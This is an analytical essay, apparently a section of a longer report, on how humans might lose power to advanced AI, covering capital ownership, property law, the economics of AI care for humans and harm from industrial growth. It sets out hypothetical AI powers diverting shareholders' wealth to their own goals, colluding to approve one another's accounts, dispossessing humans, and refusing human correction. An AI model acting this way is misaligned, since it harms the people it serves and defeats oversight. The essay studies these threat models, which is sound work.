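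People could lose cultural influence while producing more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach wide audiences, although their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural loss is especially dangerous because people may not notice it as they would notice losing a job. If their values change gradually, they may think they simply want different things. This is plausible but hard to test, since people's values have always changed and contentment with a change does not show that anything has gone wrong. A more practical worry is that people who rely on AI for news, advice and company may never use the leverage they still have, because nothing they hear suggests they should.

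### How one loss speeds up another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread damage from one system to another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the laws they obtained would increase the profits they could spend on lobbying.

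Solving a problem in one system can also make people more vulnerable in another. Suppose automation removes most jobs and the government responds with a generous basic income funded by taxes on AI. People keep their homes and can still buy food. But they no longer contribute much tax, so the government needs them less, and it can threaten to cut off the income their security entirely depends on.

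Economic and political leverage can also reinforce each other in people's favour. Workers who still have economic leverage can use it to win political rights, and voters can pass laws that strengthen workers. This mutual reinforcement suggests that an early loss or success could have large effects later, but it does not show that people must lose.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out resistance, and gives several reasons to expect it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters made the use of AI an issue in their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Resistance may depend less on whether AI actually causes a wave of layoffs than on whether people blame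 it for one.

He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. Each country might also split between people whose income depends on AI companies and people who have lost their work or independence. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. A forecast of disempowerment could then lead people to act and prevent it.

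These are good reasons to doubt that human influence will decline smoothly or at the same pace everywhere. But resistance needs leverage, which the screenwriters had because studios needed scripts. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and he accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and end up stronger. If police forces consist of machines and employers do not need workers, protesters have much less to withhold.

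People may also lose the ability to organise and object. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that challenging AI decisions takes experts, auditors and institutions with enough standing to be heard, and that these weaken if nobody uses them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on his choice of equations and are not forecasts, but the argument applies to any right that people rarely exercise.

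The disagreement is largely about timing. If people react early, as Jedlička expects, they will still have votes, jobs and human armies. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene now. They are more pessimistic because the early stages may not seem threatening while wages and public services are improving, and because any country that slows down risks falling behind the others.

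## Whether ownership and property law would protect humans

The best reply to forecasts of human exclusion starts from the fact that when a company replaces its staff with AI, the money it used to pay in wages goes to its shareholders, who are human. People could therefore lose every job and still be rich if they owned the machines.

### Income without work

Davidson replies to Kulveit and colleagues' paper in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that humans will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital, such as companies, land and data centres, which AI systems can invest for them. The outcome then depends on whether anyone pays the AI systems.

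If nobody earns wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages towards the cost of running the systems. Suppose an AI accountant earns $10 an hour and runs on computing power that costs $2 an hour. People will keep adding copies until the pay is close to $2. An AI system that spends all its pay on computing power can't save, so humans keep the capital. If the wage somehow stays at $10, Davidson says, humans can tax it at more than 50% and keep the proceeds.

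Davidson does not conclude that most people would do well, because a small fraction of people own most capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves after the transition. Even if many well-paid jobs remained, a larger share of income could go to capital, which would tend to increase inequality. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated, which he considers much more likely than the disempowerment of every human if AI systems are aligned. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

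In the discussion under his notes, a reader objected to the premise about wages. By the same reasoning, the reader wrote, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans as long as humans kept having children until they were poor. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy produces goods for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would serve humans who have money. But it would serve them only while they had money, and the argument is supposed to show that they would have it. The reader also noted that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference, and gain lasting advantages. An AI power would be more like one of these companies than like an interchangeable accountant, so it could probably save.

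Taxing an AI power might be hard. It could build a data centre for its own purposes and record the cost as a business investment, leaving little profit to tax. Human governments would also need enough leverage to make it pay.

Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues repeated the worry that people without wages depend on the state, and added that income can belong to someone in name only. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate. That would make the decline of the monarchy closer to conquest followed by a coerced settlement than to exclusion.

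### Owners who cannot follow their managers

Even secure ownership might not keep humans in control. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans to the landed aristocrats of Europe, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners did not understand well. Only the industrialist knew what a site was worth to him, so the landowner could not charge him its full value.

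Human investors might also fail to recognise the most valuable kinds of capital in an AI economy. They could try to buy a little of everything, but stock market indexes mostly contain established companies, and much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in several leading AI companies. Another replied that the law restricts AI systems at least as much, so these barriers mainly favour the humans who are allowed to invest.

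Some readers of the essay thought aristocrats were a poor example, because their heirs are still rich on average. Others answered that people notice the families that kept their fortunes and forget the rest. According to the essay, aristocrats lost their share of wealth and power, even though a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago.

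The essay's argument about managers is more worrying, because it applies even to humans who invest well. Shareholders know less about a company than the people who run it, and someone who owns a tiny share of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed than today's executives, and might be much cleverer than the owners. If an AI manager asked shareholders to approve $1 billion for a data centre, they could not tell whether the centre would increase their profits or run programs that serve the manager's own goals. They would have little basis for refusing, even though they would still own the company.

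Small losses to AI managers would add up. Suppose humans own everything at first, all wealth grows at the same rate, and the managers take a fixed fraction f of human wealth each year and reinvest it for themselves. After t years, humans own a fraction (1 − f)^t of all wealth.

| Yearly loss | Human share after 30 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
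| 2% | 55% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 21% | 8% | 0.6% |

People might not mind owning a shrinking share of the economy, because they could get richer throughout. If the economy grew by 10% a year, it would be about 117 times larger after 50 years. If humans owned all of it at the start and lost 2% of their share each year, they would then own only 36%, but that would be worth about 43 times their original wealth.

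Spending reduces the human share in the same way. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest, so they would not need new payments every year. But if people spent all the interest, their capital would stay the same size while the economy grew. If the economy grew 10% a year, their share would fall to less than 1% of its original level in 50 years. To keep their share, they would have to let their capital grow as fast as the economy.

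The table assumes that AI systems keep what humans lose. In the Industrial Revolution, the share that aristocrats lost went to other humans, as management fees do today. If humans own the AI managers, the fees only move wealth from some humans to others, which again concentrates power. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let AI systems own capital, because an owner can tell her AI system to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still collect the profits. A reader of the essay adds that reliably aligned managers would solve the problem. The aristocrats might have kept their position if every industrialist and worker they paid had been devoted to making them richer.

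The disagreement is therefore largely about alignment. Davidson's argument is strong if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, but AI powers with goals of their own might not do so. Davidson himself describes such a world, where people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert over 99% of the value elsewhere.

A balance of power might help owners a little in that world. They could ask one AI power to audit another, or move their money to whichever manager paid the highest dividends. This would limit the losses that owners could see, unless the AI powers agreed to charge the same fees and approve one another's accounts.

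### The same law for humans and AI powers

AI powers would also have to respect human property. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compares choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect her property, whatever else they value. Hanson thinks humans will be in her position once robots are vastly more capable than humans. He argues that if robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

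The post does not explain why robots would use the same law. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace says she was at first sceptical of Hanson's view but came to find it more plausible. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. To rob a minority, someone has to recruit a majority of the powerful before anyone reports him. If he succeeds, his recruits belong to a smaller group that has just shown it can rob a minority, and many of them have to worry about being next. Keeping one law for everyone would be simpler and safer for them than making an exception and having to defend its limits. Grace thinks the difficulty of recruiting a majority and the recruits' fear of being next might both restrain AI systems, because neither depends on kindness.

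Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar argument about Alaska, where people own property worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, seize that property, and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and would work and invest less. Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AI systems as a peace offer that would make trade with humans possible. Assadi's proposal, by contrast, does not require AI systems to want anything humans produce, because AI systems that owned property would leave human property alone to keep their own safe.

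Assadi's historical evidence does not quite fit this case. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80%, according to figures he gives in *48* (Filan 2026), although the country was also fighting a civil war. Filan, the interviewer, objects that property rights are useful because they encourage productive work. Humans in this future would do no productive work, so seizing their property would reduce output only if AI systems then feared losing their own.

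Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, think AIs would not fear that an AI that took property from humans would also take it from them. Two AIs can promise to leave each other's property alone without also agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Similarly, if you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you would not conclude that he steals from people. Like Critch and Krueger, they think AIs may be able to check one another's honesty in ways that humans cannot share, and that AIs might redesign themselves to make this easier. If two AIs jointly built a third that both trusted, humans could not safely join the project, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

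Human ownership of an AI economy has been compared to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict when or how the human residents would stop obeying, but it would be very surprising if the mice stayed in charge.

Assadi doubts that AI systems will find it so easy to verify one another. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he writes, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Less sophisticated AI systems might be unable to find it, which would put them in much the same position as humans. If so, AI powers would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour.

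### When robbing humans would damage an AI power's reputation

The two sides disagree about whether an AI power that breaks faith with humans looks less trustworthy to other AI powers. Let G be what it would gain by taking human property, and L the value of its own property and its dealings with other AI powers. Let d be the amount by which the theft would raise its chance of losing L. It does better to respect human property if

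d × L > G.

Suppose L is 200 and human property is worth 3. The AI power will leave the property alone if taking it would add more than 1.5 percentage points to the chance of losing everything else, so even slight suspicion among its peers could protect humans. If human property is worth 60, taking it would have to add more than 30 points to that chance to deter the AI power.

Humans who owned nearly everything would be as tempting a target as the mice, so property law may protect a modest pension much better than it protects ownership of most of the economy. This makes it difficult to combine Hanson's argument with Davidson's.

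AI powers are more likely to oppose the cancellation of human property claims when human and AI property are hard to separate. Suppose one AI power has lent money against a human's farmland, and that human owns part of a fund that also invests for two other AI powers. A court that cancelled all human property claims would leave the lender without security and throw the fund's accounts into dispute, so all three AI powers would have a selfish reason to oppose the ruling.

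Such connections could develop early, while AI systems still need things that humans own. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that AI systems that leased car factories and bought electricity from humans would outcompete any that left to build their own civilisation, as long as human laws were not too burdensome. Grace and Assadi think humans are safer if many kinds of AI mix with them in shared organisations. Grace warns especially against giving humans and AI systems separate laws, because everyone could then see where to stop enforcing the law.

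AI powers that were unsure of their future rank would also have a reason to object to robbing humans. Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. He argues that if B and C rob humans for being useless, A has to worry that it will be next. Filan replies that A still does useful work, so B and C could rob only those who do none. Assadi answers that A will eventually become obsolete too, and will then have savings but no useful work, like the humans.

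This argument requires AI progress to continue long after humans become obsolete, and older AI systems to fall behind. If older systems could keep upgrading themselves, they would have little reason to fear a rule against the useless. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded as well, but Filan thinks AI systems would be easier to improve because people can record an AI system's training and examine all its artificial neurons.

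Robbing a group does less harm to the robbers' reputation when everyone can see a clear line between victims and non-victims. Grace accepts that robbing a clearly separate group might look like a special case, so others would not expect to be robbed too. The line between humans and AI systems would be very clear, unless many people had merged with machines. For centuries, slaveholders in the Americas had secure property rights under laws that treated other people as property, and the British mill owners who bought their cotton did not fear being enslaved themselves.

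One of Assadi's own examples also suggests that this protection has limits. In the 1830s, the United States government took land from the Cherokees and other tribes that had signed treaties with it. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then took American offers less seriously, which worsened later wars. But those tribes were possible victims themselves. Their equivalent in a world of AI powers would be other humans, who might by then be too weak for their distrust to matter, so humans would need AI powers as strong as the offender to lose trust in it.

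Assadi accepts that the British colonisation of Tasmania is a plausible case of total expropriation that was rational for the colonists, though terrible for the Tasmanians. The gap in technology was enormous, and there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

If AI powers could read one another's minds well enough, robbing humans might not affect the robber's reputation. Its peers could confirm that it kept every promise to AI powers and broke promises only to humans, so they would learn nothing new from the theft. Reputation also wouldn't protect humans if all the AI powers took part in the theft and shared the proceeds.

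AI powers could even take human property without breaking any law. For example, they could introduce a 5% yearly land tax that applies to everyone. On a farm worth $1 million, the tax is $50,000. An AI firm that could earn $100,000 a year from the site can easily pay, but a farmer who earns $20,000 has to sell. Nobody has broken a promise or singled out humans, so nobody's reputation suffers. Equal treatment would not protect Hanson's retirees if they had no influence over what the law required.

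### Orangutans and voluntary exchange

Voluntary exchange can harm those who take no part in it. Loggers, plantation owners and people who buy palm oil all deal with one another voluntarily and expect to gain, but orangutans lose their forest because nobody needs their consent. Orangutans are better than humans at living in treetops, but this skill gives them little to trade. Their case counts against the broader claim, made by some optimists, that because voluntary exchange has made humans much better off, extending it to AI systems should benefit everyone.

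Unlike orangutans, humans already own property and can negotiate, sign contracts and sue. We can see how much these advantages matter by imagining a law that gave orangutans their forest. Human trustees would have to manage it, and the orangutans could not check the accounts. The orangutans would keep the forest only if humans kept obeying the law after finding a more profitable use for the land.

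If orangutans could sell the forest themselves, one might trade a hectare for a crate of fruit. The sale would be voluntary, but the orangutan would not understand what it had given up. People could make similar mistakes when trading with AI powers that understood both the goods and human buyers far better than people did. They could ask a rival AI power for advice, but they would have to trust it.

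Voluntary exchange works well for those whose property others recognise and who can judge the offers they receive. Orangutans meet neither condition, and their limited protection comes largely from people who want them to survive and are willing to give up some timber and farmland for it.

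## Concern for humans as a public good among AI systems

Once humans had nothing left to sell and could do little damage, they might depend on the goodwill of AI powers, much as orangutans depend on ours. An AI power's care is the weight it gives to human welfare as an end in itself. If several AI powers each cared a little, the outcome for humans would depend on how much care is enough and whether each power acted on its care or waited for another to do so.

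### What it costs to spare humans

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in humans would kill them because it could use their atoms, the energy in living things and all of the Sun's light. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this gain. He guessed that killing humans would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, mostly by avoiding the short delay needed to keep the Earth habitable. Because the gain is so small, he argued, even a tiny preference for humans to be alive or dead would determine whether the AI killed them.

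Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on many goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident that an AI would care nothing for the civilisation that created it.

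He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. AI systems gain almost nothing in the long run if they all expand a couple of days sooner, but a single system that expands a couple of days before its rivals may end up with a much larger share.

AI powers can therefore lose very little if they all spare humans, while one that does so alone can lose a substantial amount. Imagine ten AI powers that claim asteroids at the same speed and will run out of them in 50 months. If all ten pause for a month to spare humans, each still ends up with a tenth of the asteroids. If only one pauses, it loses about 2% of what it would have claimed, which is twenty million times a billionth.

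Soares did not expect long fights over resources, and he suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. In a balance of power, no AI has that advantage, so Christiano's worry about races applies.

### Care for something that only resembles humans

Soares accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doubted that this would save the humans who exist. He suggested that people who decided to preserve a wilderness might also change it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that cared slightly might likewise replace humans with an improved imitation, which Soares would count as killing them. He claimed that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment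 problem.

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) add that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. For example, an AI that liked conversation could probably build a better conversation partner from the same materials.

Mohseni has a formula for a milder version of this problem. Suppose an AI power gives weight α to a measure of human welfare, but only a fraction ψ of the measure tracks real welfare and the rest stays the same whatever happens to humans. The AI power then acts as if it gave real human welfare a weight of

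αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α is 0.5 and ψ is 0.1, the effective weight is only about 0.09. Soares's case is worse because the imitation humans would compete with real humans for land and energy.

One reply is that caring about others usually includes finding out what they want. If people tried to help a weaker species and it told them their plan was as bad as death, most would try something else. An AI power that cared in this way would not replace humans with imitations. But nobody knows how likely AI training is to produce this kind of care, and humans are our only example of how minds this capable treat weaker ones.

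Soares allowed that humans might get something, such as a small future on a spare asteroid, but he thought such outcomes mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. People who mainly want themselves and their families to live might disagree. On an asteroid, humans would survive and have some resources, but they would have almost no influence.

### When a little care is not enough

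In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI power's payoff is a weighted average of its own goal output (weight 1 − α) and human welfare (weight α). We can ask how large α must be when the AI power no longer needs humans and has no reason to fear them.

An extra unit of resources for humans costs the AI power (1 − α)κ, where κ is what it could produce with that unit. It gains α times what the unit adds to human welfare. The extra unit adds less as humans get more, so what matters is its value at x_h, the share that leaves humans as well off as before AI. Mohseni writes this value as u_H′(x_h). An AI power that can dictate terms will leave humans more than x_h only if

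α > κ / (κ + u_H′(x_h)).

If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h is 0.2 and u_H′(x_h) is about 1.84. The required weight is then about 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. Even if humans could bargain well, the weight would have to be at least 0.76 and 0.97 in these two cases.

In the same example, the AI power's help to humans is not proportional to how much it cares about them. It gives them nothing out of care unless α is above about 0.67 when κ is 10, or 0.95 when κ is 100. Below those levels, it always prefers to use the next unit of resources itself.

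Mohseni warns that a number such as 0.98 depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. He claims more generally that the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units. This seems to contradict Christiano, who thought a tiny preference would be enough.

The size of the universe does not settle the disagreement. If an AI power expands into space and its resources grow a thousandfold, humans need only a thousandth of their former share, but the AI power can also produce a thousand times as much in total. In the formula, κ and u_H′(x_h) both rise a thousandfold, so the required weight stays the same.

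The disagreement depends on what slight care means. One AI power might value each galaxy it can use at 1 and the survival of humanity at 0.2. If sparing humans means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, it will take the galaxy. Another might set aside a billionth of whatever it owns for humans, which is enough to spare them. Christiano's argument holds only for the second AI power. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that a model in which people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good can describe human behaviour today. If AI powers behaved similarly, that would support Christiano's argument.

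Mohseni's claim that humans would need nearly perfect care rests on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from it. Part of the case for this premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal.

The premise could be false if an AI power had a goal it could largely complete, such as proving a fixed list of theorems, and then had little use for more resources. It could also be false if AI made resources more useful to humans as fast as it made them more useful to itself. If both kinds of usefulness rose tenfold from the case where κ is 10, the required weight would still be 0.84.

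In Mohseni's computations, the required weight depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's goals grows with capability. He looked at cases where the AI is highly independent and strong in bargaining, and where humans lose a great deal if bargaining fails. The median required weight was 0.98 when the value grew with capability and 0.51, still far more than a tiny preference, when it did not.

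Some care would also be necessary if humans wanted to be able to correct the AI power and no increase in wealth could make up for losing this. Let c be the importance humans give to control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI power, and g the extent to which it achieves its goal, from 0 to 1. If the AI power can dictate terms, it accepts human control only if α is at least

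ρg / (ρg + c).

With c at 0.5 and g at 1, the required weight is 0.17 if ρ is 0.1, and 0.64 if ρ is 0.9. An AI power must therefore care more about humans to accept effective oversight than to accept oversight that rarely changes anything. An AI power that cares only slightly about humans might keep them alive and comfortable but leave them without influence.

### Why each AI power leaves the giving to others

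The cases so far involve only one AI power deciding how much to give to humans. When several AI powers care about humans, human welfare is a public good among them. If one pays for hospitals, the others that want humans to be healthy benefit too, and the one that pays cannot prevent this.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied what happens when each party decides for itself how much to give. They found that under very weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of gifts where no party wants to change its own gift given what the others give.

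Suppose ten identical AI powers together give humans g units of support. One more unit is worth a/g to each power, where a reflects how much each cares about humans, and the giver loses 1 by providing it. Each is willing to give only until a/g falls to 1, so the total is a. But every unit benefits all ten, so the group would do best by giving until 10a/g falls to 1, for a total of 10a. If a is 3, humans get 3 units instead of the 30 that would be best for the group.

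All ten AI powers would be better off if each gave 3 units. But when the other nine give 27 units in total, the tenth can keep its 3 units and humans will still be almost as well supported. Giving an extra unit doesn't help either, because the other powers then reduce their gifts by one unit in total.

Bergstrom and colleagues also found that a small redistribution of wealth among the givers doesn't change the total they give. So humans would gain nothing if a few data centres passed from one giver to another, even if the new owner was more generous.

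If AI powers care to different degrees, the most caring one gives first. If *a* is 1, 2 and 6 for three AI powers, the third supplies 6 units and the other two give nothing, because they value another unit less than the resources needed to supply it. This is a point in favour of having many AI powers, since each additional one might be generous, although the generous one would have to supply everything itself.

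Human charity does not follow this pattern. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who give in such a model falls towards zero as the economy grows. This prediction contradicts even the broadest facts about charity, and he concluded that people must also have other motives for giving. For example, someone may want to be generous herself, which nobody else's gift can satisfy.

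AI powers might also care about their own conduct. One with a firm rule against killing humans would follow it whether or not it expected its rivals to spare them. Humans might be safer with many AI powers that followed such a rule than with many that cared somewhat more about how humans fared overall.

If AI powers could act together, even slight concern for humans could achieve a great deal. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) makes this point about nobles who care very little about peasants but might all gain from a tax that helps them. If there are 1,000 nobles, and each values a dollar given to the peasants as much as one cent of their own, none of them would give alone. But a tax of $1 on each noble would give the peasants $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble.

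Forethought extends the argument to a million people who each own a galaxy and value private projects a thousand times as much as shared projects that everyone values. If they all switch to the shared projects, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off. With more parties, there is more to gain from an agreement, but each party's contribution makes less difference to the total.

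### Support and restraint

Humans would need support from AI powers, such as food, medicine or defence, which a single rich AI power could provide. They would also need every AI power able to destroy them to refrain from doing so.

Support from a single giver leads to what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Each AI power gains b if somebody pays for the support, and whoever pays loses c, which is less than b. Each would rather pay than see humans go without, but would prefer somebody else to pay. If they cannot agree on who it should be, each might pay with some probability. In the equilibrium where all n of them use the same probability, the chance that nobody pays is

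(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If supporting humans takes resources worth half of what each AI power gains from that support, the chance that no AI power provides it is 25% with two AI powers and about 46% with ten. Support becomes less likely as the number of AI powers grows, because each relies more on the others to provide it.

The problem is much smaller when support takes few resources. If those resources are worth a thousandth of what each AI power gains from the support, a group of ten fails to provide it only about once in 2,000 cases. The AI powers could also talk to one another and appoint a provider or take turns. If a misunderstanding left humans hungry, any one AI power could still step in. So AI powers that value human survival more than the resources it requires should usually manage to provide support.

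Restraint is harder because a single AI power could do the damage, for instance by releasing a pathogen. If each AI power independently refrains with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them refrain is 0.60 for ten powers and 0.08 for fifty. For humans to have a 95% chance of avoiding such damage with fifty powers, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.999.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for having many AI systems relies on some of them being aligned. The case is weaker if humans survive only when every system refrains from destroying them. If each of twenty systems independently refrains with probability 0.95, the chance that all twenty refrain is only 36%.

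The calculation is too pessimistic if AI powers are similar. If they shared a design or feared the same punishment, nearly all of them might make the same choice about whether to harm humans, and the chance that all refrain would stay closer to 95%. Much of the harm they could do would also be limited. For example, an AI power that seized one province's farmland would leave the rest of humanity alive.

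An AI power that cared enough about humans could also guard them against the others, so a single volunteer would again be enough. But protecting people from an equally strong AI power would probably take far more resources than feeding them, and a power that cared only slightly might not be willing to commit that much.

### AI powers that give may lose ground

Generous AI powers may also have less influence over time. Suppose two powers start at the same size. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10% a year, while the other gives a fifth of its output to humans and grows by 8%. After 50 years, the first is about two and a half times as large as the second.

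Mohseni proves a general version of this. He assumes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and that at least one of them cares so little about humans that, acting alone, it would take them below their pre-AI baseline. The human share then falls to x_h or less within a finite time, even if it starts higher and however generous the other AIs are. This does not have to happen if all the AIs care equally, because each can then give the same fraction of its resources and none grows faster than the others.

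In an illustrative simulation, he follows a population of AIs as they become more capable and independent. When the mix of caring and uncaring AIs stays fixed, average human welfare falls below the baseline about three-quarters of the way through this process. When uncaring AIs spread quickly, this happens less than a third of the way through. Both results depend on the numbers he chose.

The effect is strong only when gifts are large. An AI power that gave away a billionth of its output would hardly fall behind its rivals, so if Christiano is right about how few resources it would take to spare humans, competition would do little to prevent AI powers from being that generous. The effect would also weaken if AI powers had divided up the available resources and agreed to stop expanding.

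### Pledges, treaties and a paid protector

AI powers that saw these problems could try to solve them by agreement. In the example where a is 3, each of the ten could pledge 3 units on condition that all the others did the same. Measured in units of resources, each one's benefit minus what it gives is about 7.2 with the agreement and 3.0 without it, so all ten should want to sign.

But if one AI power refuses, the other nine do better to go ahead without it than to give up. They give 3 units each and end up with about 6.9, while the one that refused gives nothing and ends up with 9.9. So each power wants to be the one that refuses. The same incentive exists in any smaller group, so the agreement fails unless the signatories can commit to cancelling it if anyone stays out.

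Matching pledges have a similar weakness. If each of the ten AI powers promises to add one unit for every unit another gives, one unit from any of them produces ten in total. Each has a reason to keep giving until the total reaches 10a. But each would do better still if the other nine matched one another's gifts and it matched none.

Humans often fail at this because they cannot prove they would keep such a commitment. AI powers might do better if they could read one another's code, as Critch and Krueger suggest. Ten AI powers could also negotiate more easily than millions of people, and they might expect to deal with one another for centuries.

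Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent parties could fund shared moral goals through voluntary contracts, but came to think that the incentive to free-ride is surprisingly hard to remove. Advanced technology may even create new ways to free-ride. For example, an AI power could change its own values so that it no longer cared about humans, and then truthfully say that it had nothing to gain from such a contract.

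AI powers that make decisions in similar ways might not need an agreement. One that runs nearly the same program as nine others might treat its own choice as evidence of what they will choose. If it expects the others to give whenever it does, it has reason to keep giving until the total reaches 10a. Forethought discusses this reasoning mainly for agents in distant parts of the universe that cannot communicate. The reasoning depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and Soares says that the version applied to distant agents has always looked like mumbo-jumbo to him.

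Governments usually pay for public goods by taxing people, whether or not they want to contribute. In a balance of power, there is no government above the AI powers, but if one of them refused to contribute, the others could combine against it. They could write the protection of humans into the treaties they already use for trade and inspections, so that a power that refused to contribute would also lose the benefits of those treaties. Forethought doubts that social norms can work in groups larger than a few hundred or a few thousand, but a group of ten AI powers is well below that limit.

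Sanctions have to be large enough to remove the advantage of leaving humans nothing. Mohseni compares AIs that leave humans a share of their resources with AIs that leave nothing. The AIs that leave nothing spread unless their expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources confiscated) is at least as large as the share the others leave. If that share is 20% and inspectors catch 80% of the AIs that leave nothing, the penalty has to be at least a quarter of an offender's resources. If the share is only a billionth, a tiny penalty is enough.

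The inspectors may be AIs from the same population. In that case, the chance of detection falls as more AIs stop giving, because fewer honest inspectors remain. In the same example, if the penalty is half of an offender's resources, sanctions eventually eliminate the AIs that give nothing, provided they make up less than half of the population. If they make up more than half, they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends that inspectors come from outside the population they inspect, but probably only other AI powers could inspect AI powers.

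The AI powers could also jointly pay one of their number, or a new AI system built for the purpose, to protect humans. A single guard would be easier to hold responsible than ten powers that had each promised restraint. If they gave the guard land, weapons and power stations at the start, they could not weaken it later by withholding money. But a guard strong enough to stop any AI power might also threaten the balance of power among them, and a weak one could do little more than report violations. The guard would also need to care about humans itself, or answer to others who did.

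AI powers with no concern for humans would gain nothing from these arrangements. Powers that did care could compensate them for not harming humans, and this might take few resources if harming humans would increase the indifferent powers' resources by only a billionth. But such compensation would invite the repeated extortion that Byrnes warned about.

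## Harm to humans as a side effect of industrial growth

AI powers could keep every promise not to attack humans and still make the Earth uninhabitable for them by building factories and power stations. Industry needs land, energy, water and minerals, and it releases pollution and heat. People could lose their farms or a livable climate this way without anyone intending to harm them.

### Deaths that nobody intends

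*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sorts such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. An omnicide is intentional if states, institutions, individuals or AI systems mean to kill at least some of the victims, and unintentional otherwise.

One story of an unintentional omnicide begins with language models that handle business correspondence and robots that many people regard as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights and later let AI systems run for office. Robots take over most work, buy most goods and outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and some industry releases pollution that poisons people but does not harm machines. A few years after the world gives up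 agriculture, most of the remaining humans have starved or died from other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to prevent, not as a forecast. The robots in the story have pledged to donate their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators. Feeding everyone would take only a small part of such an economy, and they don't adequately explain why nobody does it. The machines also kill humans who protest violently, so the story ends partly in conquest, not only in exclusion.

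### Competition for what people need

AI industry would compete for everything that goes into producing food. Suppose a cubic metre of water earns a farmer 20 cents but would earn a chip factory $5. The farmer would then have the same reason to sell her water as to sell her land. With enough cheap energy, people could replace the water by desalinating seawater, and some of the land by growing crops in heated greenhouses. A shortage of land or water would therefore do much more harm if AI powers were bidding for the energy as well.

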